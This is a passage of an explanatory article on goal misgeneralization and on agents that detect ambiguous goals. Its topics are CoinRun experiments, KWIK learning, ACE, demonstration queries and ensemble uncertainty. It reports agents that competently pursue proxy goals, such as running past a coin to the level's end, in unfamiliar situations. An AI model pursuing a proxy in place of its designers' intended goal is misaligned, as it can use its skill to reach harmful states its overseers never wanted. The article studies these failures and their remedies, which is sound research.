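# AI agents that recognize an ambiguous goal and ask, defer or act cautiously

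## How training can leave an agent's goal ambiguous

Researchers in AI safety have proposed and tested agents that recognize when their goal is ambiguous or their situation is unfamiliar, and then ask a person, hand over the decision or act cautiously. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a game player, a robot controller or a language model that operates a computer. Developers mostly train agents from examples and rewards, and this training can fit several goals that lead to different actions only in new situations. The central open question is whether an agent can detect ambiguity in a goal it has learned.

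### Policies, rewards and CoinRun

An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a reward function scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Designers convey the intended goal, meaning what they or the user want the system to pursue, only through these scores. Training produces a policy that scored well in the situations it encountered during training.

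The standard example of how this can go wrong is CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game whose levels are randomly generated so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing them. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

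On the training levels, the goals "get the coin" and "run right" earn exactly the same reward. Running right is a proxy goal, which means it earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but not in every later situation. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal there. Langosco and colleagues consider this more dangerous than a more ordinary failure, such as getting stuck or dying, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

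The agent's behavior in training fits "run to the wall" as well as "run right", so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. Two parts of one trained system had learned different proxy goals. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, so an agent that used them to check its goal would have found no sign that the coin mattered.

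A little variety in training largely prevents the problem in this game. Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved goal generalization. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level collected coins wherever they were placed.

### Why reward does not settle the goal

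CoinRun's reward function contained no mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives the system a goal that imperfectly matches the intended one, from misgeneralization, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Shah and colleagues describe misgeneralization in terms of two functions that both score well on the training data but differ on later data. Training can produce either function, depending on chance and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and training algorithm to favor some solutions over others.

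Their smallest example involves no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by finding weights for cost, number of stops and night travel that reproduce her past choices; it then books the flight with the highest weighted sum. In both training examples Alice took a non-stop night flight over flights with one stop. Her choices reduce to three conditions on the weights:

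- 3 × cost ≥ stops
- night ≥ cost + stops
- cost + night ≥ stops

Alice's real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night travel, and they satisfy all three conditions. So do the weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes expensive flights at night. An assistant that learns these second weights makes no errors in training and then books the worst available flight by Alice's standards. Every set of weights that satisfies the conditions is a candidate goal, meaning a goal that is still possible given the system's evidence. Goal ambiguity exists when the evidence fits two or more goals that call for different actions. The assistant's data was ambiguous in this sense, but the assistant kept only one set of weights, so it had no record of the ambiguity.

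Training can also include situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy, but too rarely to rule out the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended one. They model real training as finding any policy whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a small margin of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that margin, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can meet this standard. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it doesn't contradict the finding that 2% was enough in CoinRun. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting systems to report what they know, includes a similar general lemma that training in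 an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in misgeneralization.

Evidence suggests that an agent with an ambiguous training history does not hesitate when its possible goals conflict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in combinations that training had not covered. A single score per object predicted which of the two the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents had consistent preferences even where training had not specified any. Shape usually weighed more than color, and goals from an earlier stage of training persisted after a later one. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, color weighed more than shape: an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line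 chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. These are toy settings, and the two results suggest that it is hard to predict which feature an agent will favor.

Training may even remove traces of ambiguity that a model had at the start. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a small language model two patterns of response. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers on A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63 and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The team built the failure in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common such failures are. They also analyzed a simplified mathematical model in which training only shifts weight among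 fixed policies. In that model, the weight of any policy that earns less than the highest reward goes to zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward, as "get the coin" and "run right" do, the one that started with more weight keeps gaining weight relative to the other.

### The tank fable and ambiguity identification

Years before the CoinRun experiment, some researchers were asking for systems that notice such gaps, and they explained the problem with a story. In the story, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well, even on photographs held back from training, but failed on new ones. All the pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and all the pictures of empty woods from a sunny one, so the network had learned to measure brightness.

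The tank story is a fable. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, collects decades of retellings that disagree about whether the network was telling tanks from trees or Soviet tanks from American ones, and about whether it was relying on the weather, the time of day or the developing of the film. The investigation found no original source and suggests that the story grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Even the 1992 version by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, which later papers cite and *Detecting Tanks* quotes, introduces it as a "legend". The same error has been documented in real classifiers, though. Shah and colleagues mention one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

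Soares and Fallenstein described the general problem in 2014 in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, written at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They asked how a system, given training data and a model of the world, can find the dimensions that the data doesn't cover, so that it can ask its operators about them. They called this "ambiguity identification". They were worried about a system that learns human values from labeled examples. If the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest generalization may be that human-shaped things mimicking happiness are good.

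Any new situation differs from the training data in countless ways, most of which do not matter, so a system that asks about the differences may reach the important ones too late. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a hypothetical system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and asks whether the happy human shapes need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

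The longer name "inductive ambiguity identification" comes from a 2016 agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which credits it to the earlier agenda. "Inductive" refers to generalizing from examples. In their version of the fable, the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and the American ones under cloud. A good classifier would recognize that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask the user for clarification, but only when necessary. They reviewed existing tools, including KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner answers only where all its remaining hypotheses agree. The main obstacle they identified is that guarantees of this kind depend on realizability, the assumption that the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers. For example, a classifier with no variable for the influence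 of light cannot be uncertain about it.

### Ambiguous goals, ambiguous instructions and unfamiliar situations

An agent may have reason to ask when training left its learned goal ambiguous, when someone has just given it an instruction that can be read two ways, or when its situation is unfamiliar. Discussions often conflate these reasons, but small changes to CoinRun can produce each one separately.

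On an ordinary training level with the coin at the right-hand end, the agent's learned goal is ambiguous even though the scene is familiar and nobody has given an instruction. Everything the agent has experienced fits both "get the coin" and "run right", and on this level both goals lead to the same moves.

Suppose designers have trained an agent on varied levels until it reliably fetches whichever coin the player means. The player then types "get the coin" in a level with a red coin and a blue coin, a kind of level the agent has seen thousands of times. The instruction is ambiguous even though training has settled what the agent pursues, because only the player can say which coin they mean.

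An agent can face an unfamiliar situation even when neither its goal nor its instruction is in doubt. For example, an agent trained with coins in random places may well perform badly if the sky is a color that no training level used. When Shah and colleagues turned another trained agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Asking what the designers wanted would not help in such cases.

In the original test, which moved the coin, the agent's learned goal is ambiguous but the scene is only mildly unfamiliar, because the agent has seen every object on the screen before. A detector of unfamiliar images could therefore miss the moved coin and still flag the repainted sky. Ambiguous instructions are easier to handle in one respect, because the words contain both readings, whereas an agent that has learned to run right may have no representation of the goal it failed to learn.

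### Kinds of uncertainty

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike those in the system's training data. A system's uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data or an answer could supply. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that the boundary between the two depends on the model in use. A coin toss, for example, counts as random until someone knows the coin's full physical state. If an enemy in CoinRun turned left or right at random, uncertainty about its next move would be aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether the designers want the agent to reach the coin or the right-hand end of the level is epistemic.

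More data does not always resolve the ambiguity, however. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) criticizes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever shrinks when data accumulates. Some of it remains after any amount of data from one source but disappears with a single sample from another. In CoinRun, a million more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not show whether the goal is to reach the coin or the end of the level, but one rewarded level with the coin in the middle could, at least in principle. An uncertainty estimate that falls automatically as training continues will therefore be low even where the goal is still ambiguous. Good calibration, meaning agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right, does not help either if measured only on levels where both goals lead to the same behavior.

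### From detection to an answer

Broader training fixes the problem in CoinRun because the designers know which situations make the goals lead to different behavior and can generate them. In other tasks, designers may not know which situations do this, or, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, the goals may lead to the same behavior in every situation available before deployment.

Systems that ask or act cautiously mostly follow the same loop, though few include every step. First, the system computes a warning sign, such as disagreement among candidate goals, an estimate of its own uncertainty or a score for how unfamiliar the input is. Shah and colleagues suggest representing all the functions that do well on the training data and deferring to humans where these disagree. They caution that requiring unanimity may make the system too conservative, and that averaging over the functions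 makes its behavior depend on how plausible the designers judged each one beforehand.

The system then decides whether the sign is strong enough to justify an interruption. One measure of the burden of these interruptions is the ask rate, the share of time steps or tasks in which the system asks. A system that asks once per task has an ask rate of 100% by task and perhaps 1% by time step.

An agent's options when its goal is ambiguous depend on whether a mentor is available. A mentor is a person or trusted system that the agent can ask for an action or a judgment. In CoinRun, where researchers have since tested asking for help, the agent could ask whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level, then continue playing by itself. It could also defer by letting the mentor choose the moves. If no one can answer, it could take a fallback action such as standing still, though this is not always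 safe in a game with moving enemies.

Finally, the system uses the mentor's answer to rule out some candidate goals, so the same doubt need not come up on the next level. Systems without this step hand over control each time and learn nothing about the goal.

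## Keeping several candidate goals and acting where they agree

The most direct way to handle an ambiguous goal is to keep every goal that fits the data, whereas the flight-booking assistant kept only one. The agent acts when the same action is best under all its candidate goals and otherwise asks a mentor. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalized this rule in the KWIK framework.

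The opening example in "Knows What It Knows" shows what can go wrong when a learner keeps only its best guess. An agent repeatedly crosses a small network that has three routes. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, and the agent has to learn the weights from the costs of the roads it takes. It tries the middle route first, at a cost of 13. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit everything it has observed and put the other two routes at 14 each, so an agent that adopts these weights takes the middle route forever. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, which put the top route at 12. A KWIK learner works out which costs are the same under all weights that fit its observations. It can tell that the bottom route costs more than 13, but it can't yet determine the cost of one road on the top route. It therefore tries the top route and finds that it has the lowest cost.

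### The KWIK algorithm

A hypothesis in KWIK is a function that gives an output for every input. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses that is assumed to include the correct one. It receives inputs one at a time, possibly in the worst order for it, and responds to each with either an output or "don't know". A run fails if any output is wrong by more than a set margin, and the probability of failure must stay below a set limit. The learner observes the correct output only after answering "don't know", and there must be an upper bound on how many times it gives that answer.

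If the set of hypotheses is finite and the observations contain no errors, a simple procedure called the enumeration algorithm meets these conditions:

1. Start with all the hypotheses.
2. For each new input, compute the output of every remaining hypothesis.
3. If the outputs are all the same, give that output.
4. If they differ, answer "don't know", observe the correct output and remove every hypothesis that gave a different one.

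The algorithm answers "don't know" only when at least two hypotheses disagree. At least one of them must be wrong, and step 4 removes it. The correct hypothesis is never removed, so a set of |H| hypotheses allows at most |H| − 1 "don't know" answers.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With 10 patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who only memorized results might have to see every group. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the enumeration algorithm answers "don't know" at most 89 times.

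### Three candidate goals in CoinRun

The algorithm can be applied to goals if the input is a situation and each hypothesis outputs the best action for one candidate goal. For example, an agent trained on the ambiguous CoinRun levels might keep three candidates: "coin", "right wall" and "either", which means whichever of the two it can reach sooner.

| Situation | "Coin" | "Right wall" | "Either" | Result |
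|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training level, coin at the wall | Run right | Run right | Run right | The agent runs right |
| Coin on a ledge just overhead, wall far away | Jump | Run right | Jump | The agent asks, the mentor chooses "jump", and "right wall" is out |
| Coin at the top of a long climb, wall close by | Climb | – | Run right | The agent asks, the mentor chooses "climb", and "either" is out |
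| Any later level | Go to the coin | – | – | The agent goes to the coin |

With three candidates, the agent never needs more than two questions, so the share of levels on which it asks approaches zero as it plays more levels. It may need only one question, depending on the order of the levels. If the level with the long climb had come first, running right would have been the best action under both "right wall" and "either", and the mentor's answer would have ruled out both.

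The agent also skips questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does. When the coin lies on the floor between the agent and the wall, running right serves all three goals, so the agent runs right and picks up the coin without knowing which goal the designers intended.

### The cost of never guessing

Answering two questions is little work, but the number of candidates can grow quickly. A goal that depends on an unknown subset of 20 features has more than a million possible versions. Some large sets have a structure that keeps the number of questions low. If the goal is a weighted sum of *d* features, as in the route example, *d* exact observations are enough. Other sets can require far more, such as when there are *n* yes-or-no features and the correct rule is that certain ones must all be present. The number of times a KWIK learner may have to answer "don't know" then grows like 2 to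 the power *n*/2. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can instead guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most *n* + 1 times.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, worked out how much allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of times a learner must answer "don't know" and ask. Their learner asks when its hypotheses are substantially split, and follows the majority when only a few disagree. If the majority is wrong, only those few hypotheses remain, and the learner can finish with the ordinary enumeration algorithm. Allowing one mistake reduces the maximum number of "don't know" answers from |H| − 1 to roughly the square root of 2|H|. For 5,000 hypotheses, the maximum falls from 4,999 to about 100. Allowing a mistake is reasonable for a spam filter, but not for the safety-critical systems that Taylor and colleagues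 had in mind, where one small mistake can be catastrophic.

The enumeration algorithm also relies on error-free answers. If the mentor in CoinRun chooses "run right" by mistake once, the algorithm permanently deletes the correct goal. Li and colleagues give other algorithms that average over noisy observations, but these need many more observations. By their formula, learning a single unknown probability to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes 185 "don't know" answers.

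Computing time is another difficulty, because the algorithm evaluates every remaining hypothesis on every input. According to Taylor and colleagues, efficient KWIK algorithms existed as of 2016 only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists and linear functions of a few variables. The possible settings of a neural network fit neither description. Conformal prediction avoids some of these difficulties by accepting some errors. It outputs a set of plausible answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

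### When the intended goal is not on the list

The guarantee against mistakes depends on realizability, the assumption that the true goal is on the agent's list. Suppose the CoinRun agent's list contained only "right wall" and "run right". On ordinary levels, running right serves both goals, so the agent would run past the coin without asking. It would not discover the mistake, because a KWIK learner observes the correct output only after answering "don't know". The enumeration algorithm can discover that its list is inadequate if an answer eliminates every hypothesis, but it gets an answer only when the hypotheses disagree.

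Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case as an open problem. Three years later, *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxed the assumption so that the hypotheses only had to approximate the truth. An efficient agnostic learner still produces an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but learning can be substantially slower even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues write that under the relaxed assumption, the number of answers the user must provide may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. A list with no goal resembling "coin" would not meet even the relaxed assumption, because none of its goals approximates the true one.

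Later work found similar penalties in related settings. *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (2021) constructs problems of size *n* that a learner can solve with about log *n* queries if it assumes that one of its hypotheses is exactly right. Without that assumption, a learner needs closer to the square root of *n* queries, and the gap is still exponential when the hypotheses are at most slightly wrong. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that can ask an expert which action to take. The answers can save a great deal of experimentation if the expert's policy is among those the learner considers. Otherwise, in the worst case, asking the expert is no better than trying actions in a simulator, even when some policy the learner considers earns as much reward as the expert's. The same work notes that it is unreasonable to assume that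 a human adviser's policy is among those the learner considers.

These are worst-case results, and a particular task may be much easier, but they suggest that no simple repair to KWIK will remove the need for a good list of hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues proposed replacing the list with a single joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. It might then be enough for this distribution to be a mixture that includes a good one, but exact reasoning with such a joint distribution would be intractable.

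### Refining one concept and noticing another

A learner can also ask many sensible-looking questions without ever asking the important one. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the wiki Arbital, explains this with a version of the tank fable in which the tanks appear in the sunny pictures. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the classifier probably learns it first. A standard query algorithm then looks for the exact boundary of that concept, and may show the user random pixels at intermediate brightness. The user doesn't know what these are for and truthfully labels them "not tanks". The classifier then learns that only very bright pictures count as tanks.

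Every answer in this story is correct and removes some hypotheses, yet the classifier ends up more precise about the wrong concept. Yudkowsky wants a system to notice that the user could plausibly have meant more than one idea, even if one is much simpler than the others. It could then ask whether the user meant tanks, sunny days or bright pictures. The enumeration algorithm instead treats a thousand brightness thresholds as a thousand hypotheses, and a disagreement between two of them triggers a question just as one between brightness and tanks does.

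Strange queries are a known problem in active learning, the study of learners that choose their own questions. Another wiki page, *Reliable prediction* (2016), mentions a partial remedy, which is to draw the questions from a realistic model of those that might come up. A classifier restricted to realistic photographs would eventually ask about a tank under cloud, and the answer would be evidence against classifying by brightness. The classifier would still need the concept of a tank to use that answer.

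Yudkowsky lists several ways to find the second concept. One is to prevent the learner from using the concept it has learned, train it again and check whether it finds a substantially different one. Another is to generate random examples of the learned concept and test whether they differ systematically from the real positive examples. Bright pictures generated at random would mostly contain no tanks, so the comparison would reveal a feature that "bright" doesn't cover.

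A reader commenting on Arbital's copy of the page doubted that the difficulty was one of learning. The reader argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two proposed classifications, so the real issue was whether the system would be motivated to ask. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot rely on having solved that problem. Present-day language models support part of the objection, since they can readily describe both readings of the tank pictures. The reply still applies to a game-playing agent like the one in CoinRun, whose only information about what its designers want is its reward.

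### Two candidate goals from unlabeled levels

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used a method called ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", to produce a second candidate goal in the CoinRun game. The team first repeated the moved-coin experiment with a standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. This agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, only slightly more often than a baseline that moved right with random jumps, which got it 55.50% of the time. The standard agent mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its way. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

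The ACE agent also began on the training levels, where it recorded which situations brought reward. It then explored 50 of the new levels, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two hypotheses about what was rewarded: reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin. The new levels mattered because the two rewards differ only there. A more general way to obtain such candidate goals is to train a diverse ensemble, a group of models that fit the same labeled data but differ on unlabeled data.

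The agent could then show a human two images, each of a situation that scored highly under one hypothesis, and the human picked the one with the coin, which gave the agent one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward, and then got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over baseline, in percentage points |
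|---|---|---|
| Baseline that moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| "Prudent" ACE agent, no human answer | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The "prudent" agent received no answer and maximized the average of the two rewards. This differs from acting only where the candidate goals agree, because an averaging agent can choose an action that is excellent for one goal and useless for the other. If the goals conflict, it follows whichever offers more reward. Averaging worked fairly well here because an agent can often collect the coin and still head for the wall. Planning for the worst case over the candidates would be more cautious.

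The experiment shows an agent going from ambiguous training to asking a useful question, and a single answer led to a large improvement. But the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the evidence comes from one game. Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as proprietary and do not explain how it generates its hypotheses, so it is hard to judge whether it would find the right pair of goals in a richer environment. The ACE agent also gathered images from the new kind of level and then practiced on it. The standard agent had no such access, so some of the ACE agent's improvement may come from that practice. An agent that meets a new situation only once, where its first action may do irreversible harm, could not prepare in this way.

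### Finding gaps in a person's demonstrations

A robot that learns from demonstrations can look for ambiguity before it acts. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The robot models a person's goal as a weighted sum of features, such as how upright the cup is and how far the arm stays from a laptop, and infers the weights from the person's movements.

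If the distance to the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so they leave the weight on that feature undetermined. Features that people consistently attend to vary less. The method, called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, uses this difference in three steps:

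1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares the result with simulations in which a policy either pursued or ignored that feature. From this it infers the most probable set of underspecified features.
2. It names those features to the person, for example by stating that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations that take them into account.
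3. It learns the weights from both sets of demonstrations, relying mainly on the new ones for the features it named and on the original ones for the rest.

Merker and colleagues first tested this with simulated people, who gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, then up to five targeted ones. With one neglected feature, the method recovered the intended goal better than asking about random features did. It also did better with two, though how much better depended on which two were neglected. When the team added four irrelevant objects to the scene, a language model filtered them out beforehand so that the robot would not ask about them.

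Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. Before giving new demonstrations, they either received no guidance, watched the robot carry out the task as it currently understood it, or heard which feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature raised the quality of the learned goal by 0.021 on a normalized scale. Quality fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot, and watching often led them to misidentify the problem. Participants did not find the task less demanding when the robot named the feature, and they did not clearly prefer this approach. Five preferred hearing the feature, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

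The human study tested only the question, because the robot always named the correct feature. Much of the benefit came from the weighting in the third step. Without it, quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the team applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The question may therefore help mainly by letting the robot know what the person was attending to.

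This method also needs a good list of features. If the list omits something the person cares about, or the language model wrongly filters it out, the robot cannot ask about it. The features also have to vary separately. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats the variances as independent, although real features are often correlated. In CoinRun's training levels, an extreme case, every successful run ends at both the coin and the wall, so the final distance to each is always close to zero. A test based on variation in those distances would classify both features as well specified, and the agent would have no reason to ask which one mattered.

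## Estimating what a neural network does not know

The enumeration algorithm compares goals on an explicit list. A trained neural network has no such list, and any goal it has learned is spread across its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers therefore estimate its uncertainty indirectly, from the probabilities it outputs or from how much these vary between several versions of the network.

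### Output probabilities and entropy

A policy network usually outputs a probability for each available action. The simplest warning sign is how evenly it spreads these probabilities, which entropy measures in bits. If there are two possible actions and the network gives one of them probability *p*, the entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, about 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.99, and zero when *p* is 1.

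High entropy can have different causes. A CoinRun agent might give "jump" and "run right" equal probability because it has no experience of the situation, or because both moves work. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that a language-model agent's entropy may likewise reflect harmless variety among equally good actions. Low entropy can mislead too, since an agent that has learned to run right may give that move nearly all the probability even as it passes the coin.

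### Ensembles and dropout

Comparing several networks gives more information. In a deep ensemble, developers train the same kind of network several times on the same data, with different random starting weights. The networks' predictions usually agree on inputs similar to the training data but may differ where the data doesn't determine the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) dates committees of neural networks back to at least 1990 and the deep-learning version to 2017. The main drawback is the extra computation, because ten networks require ten full training runs.

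Dropout offers an approximation that takes less computation. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training, originally to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely. In 2015 Gal and Ghahramani proposed keeping it on after training. As *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) describes the method, the user runs the same input through the network many times with different parts switched off, then takes the average output as the prediction and the spread as epistemic uncertainty.

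The justification for using dropout to estimate uncertainty is Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian learner would consider every possible setting of the weights, in proportion to how well the data and its prior assumptions support it. This is impractical for a large network, so each dropout pass approximates one sample from that distribution over weights, though all the passes come from a single training run.

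*VOLTA* (2026) recounts that the original deep-ensembles paper found ensembles clearly outperformed dropout on unfamiliar inputs. Recent results are more mixed. In image tests by *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), deep ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration and were best at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. But on the most heavily distorted images, the ensemble was right only 57.5% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found that, on recordings of brain signals, dropout beat every other method tested, including deep ensembles.

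The best method also depends on what the estimate is for. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared 14 methods on data with several human labels per item, including 10,000 photographs with about 50 labels each. The spread of labels let them estimate how much of a network's error a perfect predictor could have avoided. On the photographs, a method's rank at finding this avoidable error was almost unrelated to its rank at flagging unfamiliar images, with a correlation of 0.18 for images somewhat like the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. A method that flags unfamiliar images well may therefore be poor at finding gaps in what a network has learned.

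### Splitting entropy into two parts

An ensemble allows a standard decomposition, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces to work by Depeweg and colleagues in 2018:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities. Subtracting the average of the members' own entropies leaves their disagreement, which is the mutual information between the prediction and the network's weights. This is how much an observer would learn about the action, on average, from finding out which member chose it. Researchers usually interpret the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

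Suppose a CoinRun agent stands under a coin and can either jump for it or run right, the action that serves the proxy goal. An ensemble might produce any of these results:

| Probability of "run right" | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from every member | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99 from half the members, 0.01 from the other half | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
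| 0.99 from every member | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

The method works well when an ensemble's predictions are split between 0.99 and 0.01. Some members have learned to run right and others to get the coin, so an agent that asks whenever disagreement exceeds half a bit would ask here. Total entropy alone could not distinguish this split from a case where every member predicts 0.5, because it is 1 bit in both.

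If every member gives 0.5, the formula attributes all the uncertainty to randomness. That is correct for a coin toss but could be wrong for a goal, because each member might have learned that both goals are possible, and one answer from the designers would then show which they intended. Lin and colleagues note that treating a single network as the whole ensemble sets disagreement to zero, so any missing knowledge counts as randomness.

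Some researchers doubt that the two parts can be separated this way. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found incoherencies in both measures and questioned whether they add up to a total. Separating them can also bring little practical benefit. On two datasets where avoidable error and total error clearly differed, Paplhám and colleagues found that combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible result than using one alone.

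*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) examines questions with several correct answers, such as naming one princess in the film *Frozen*. If two answers are equally correct and half the networks in an ensemble are certain of each, the networks disagree as much as possible, although their average prediction is exactly right. In the paper's tests, uncertainty estimates fell to near-random performance on such questions. The researchers also proved that entropy and disagreement are useful when there is only one correct answer, which is closer to the case of an agent whose designers intended one goal. But their guarantee that confident predictions are usually right requires the network's average error to be small, and the error of a CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the wall is no longer small once the coin moves.

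### When every member learns the same goal

An ensemble fails most seriously when every member assigns a probability of 0.99 to running right but the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. Disagreement is zero, as it would be if every member had learned the intended goal, so no disagreement threshold would make the agent ask. This can easily happen because the members share their data, architecture and training algorithm. If these favor "run right" as the simpler solution, adding members will mostly repeat the same mistake.

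*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shows that most members of an ensemble can share a preference that their training did not settle. The researchers repeated the yellow-line maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues in a smaller maze with 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents again strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Training had left the choice between color and shape equally open in both tests, but an ensemble of these agents would probably disagree much more in the test with the green line.

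A screen makes yellow from red and green light, and the agents received these as separate channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that an agent's preference depended largely on which channel it had learned to use, rather than on a choice between "line" and "yellow object", the two goals a person would think of. Disagreement can thus reveal an ambiguous goal even when none of the members has learned the intended one.

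Some alternatives are also so rare that a small ensemble is likely to miss them. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A random sample of five of these agents would include it about 1% of the time.

Some evidence from language models comes from reward models, which are networks that score responses by how likely people are to prefer them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from different random seeds at each of three sizes. For each task, they turned each language model into five reward models, giving 25 per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

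This diversity was useful. A larger reward model judged how often summaries of Reddit posts improved on those of the original language model when different reward models did the selecting:

- A single reward model's choices won 85.3% of the time.
- An ensemble of five that shared one pretraining run won 87.3%.
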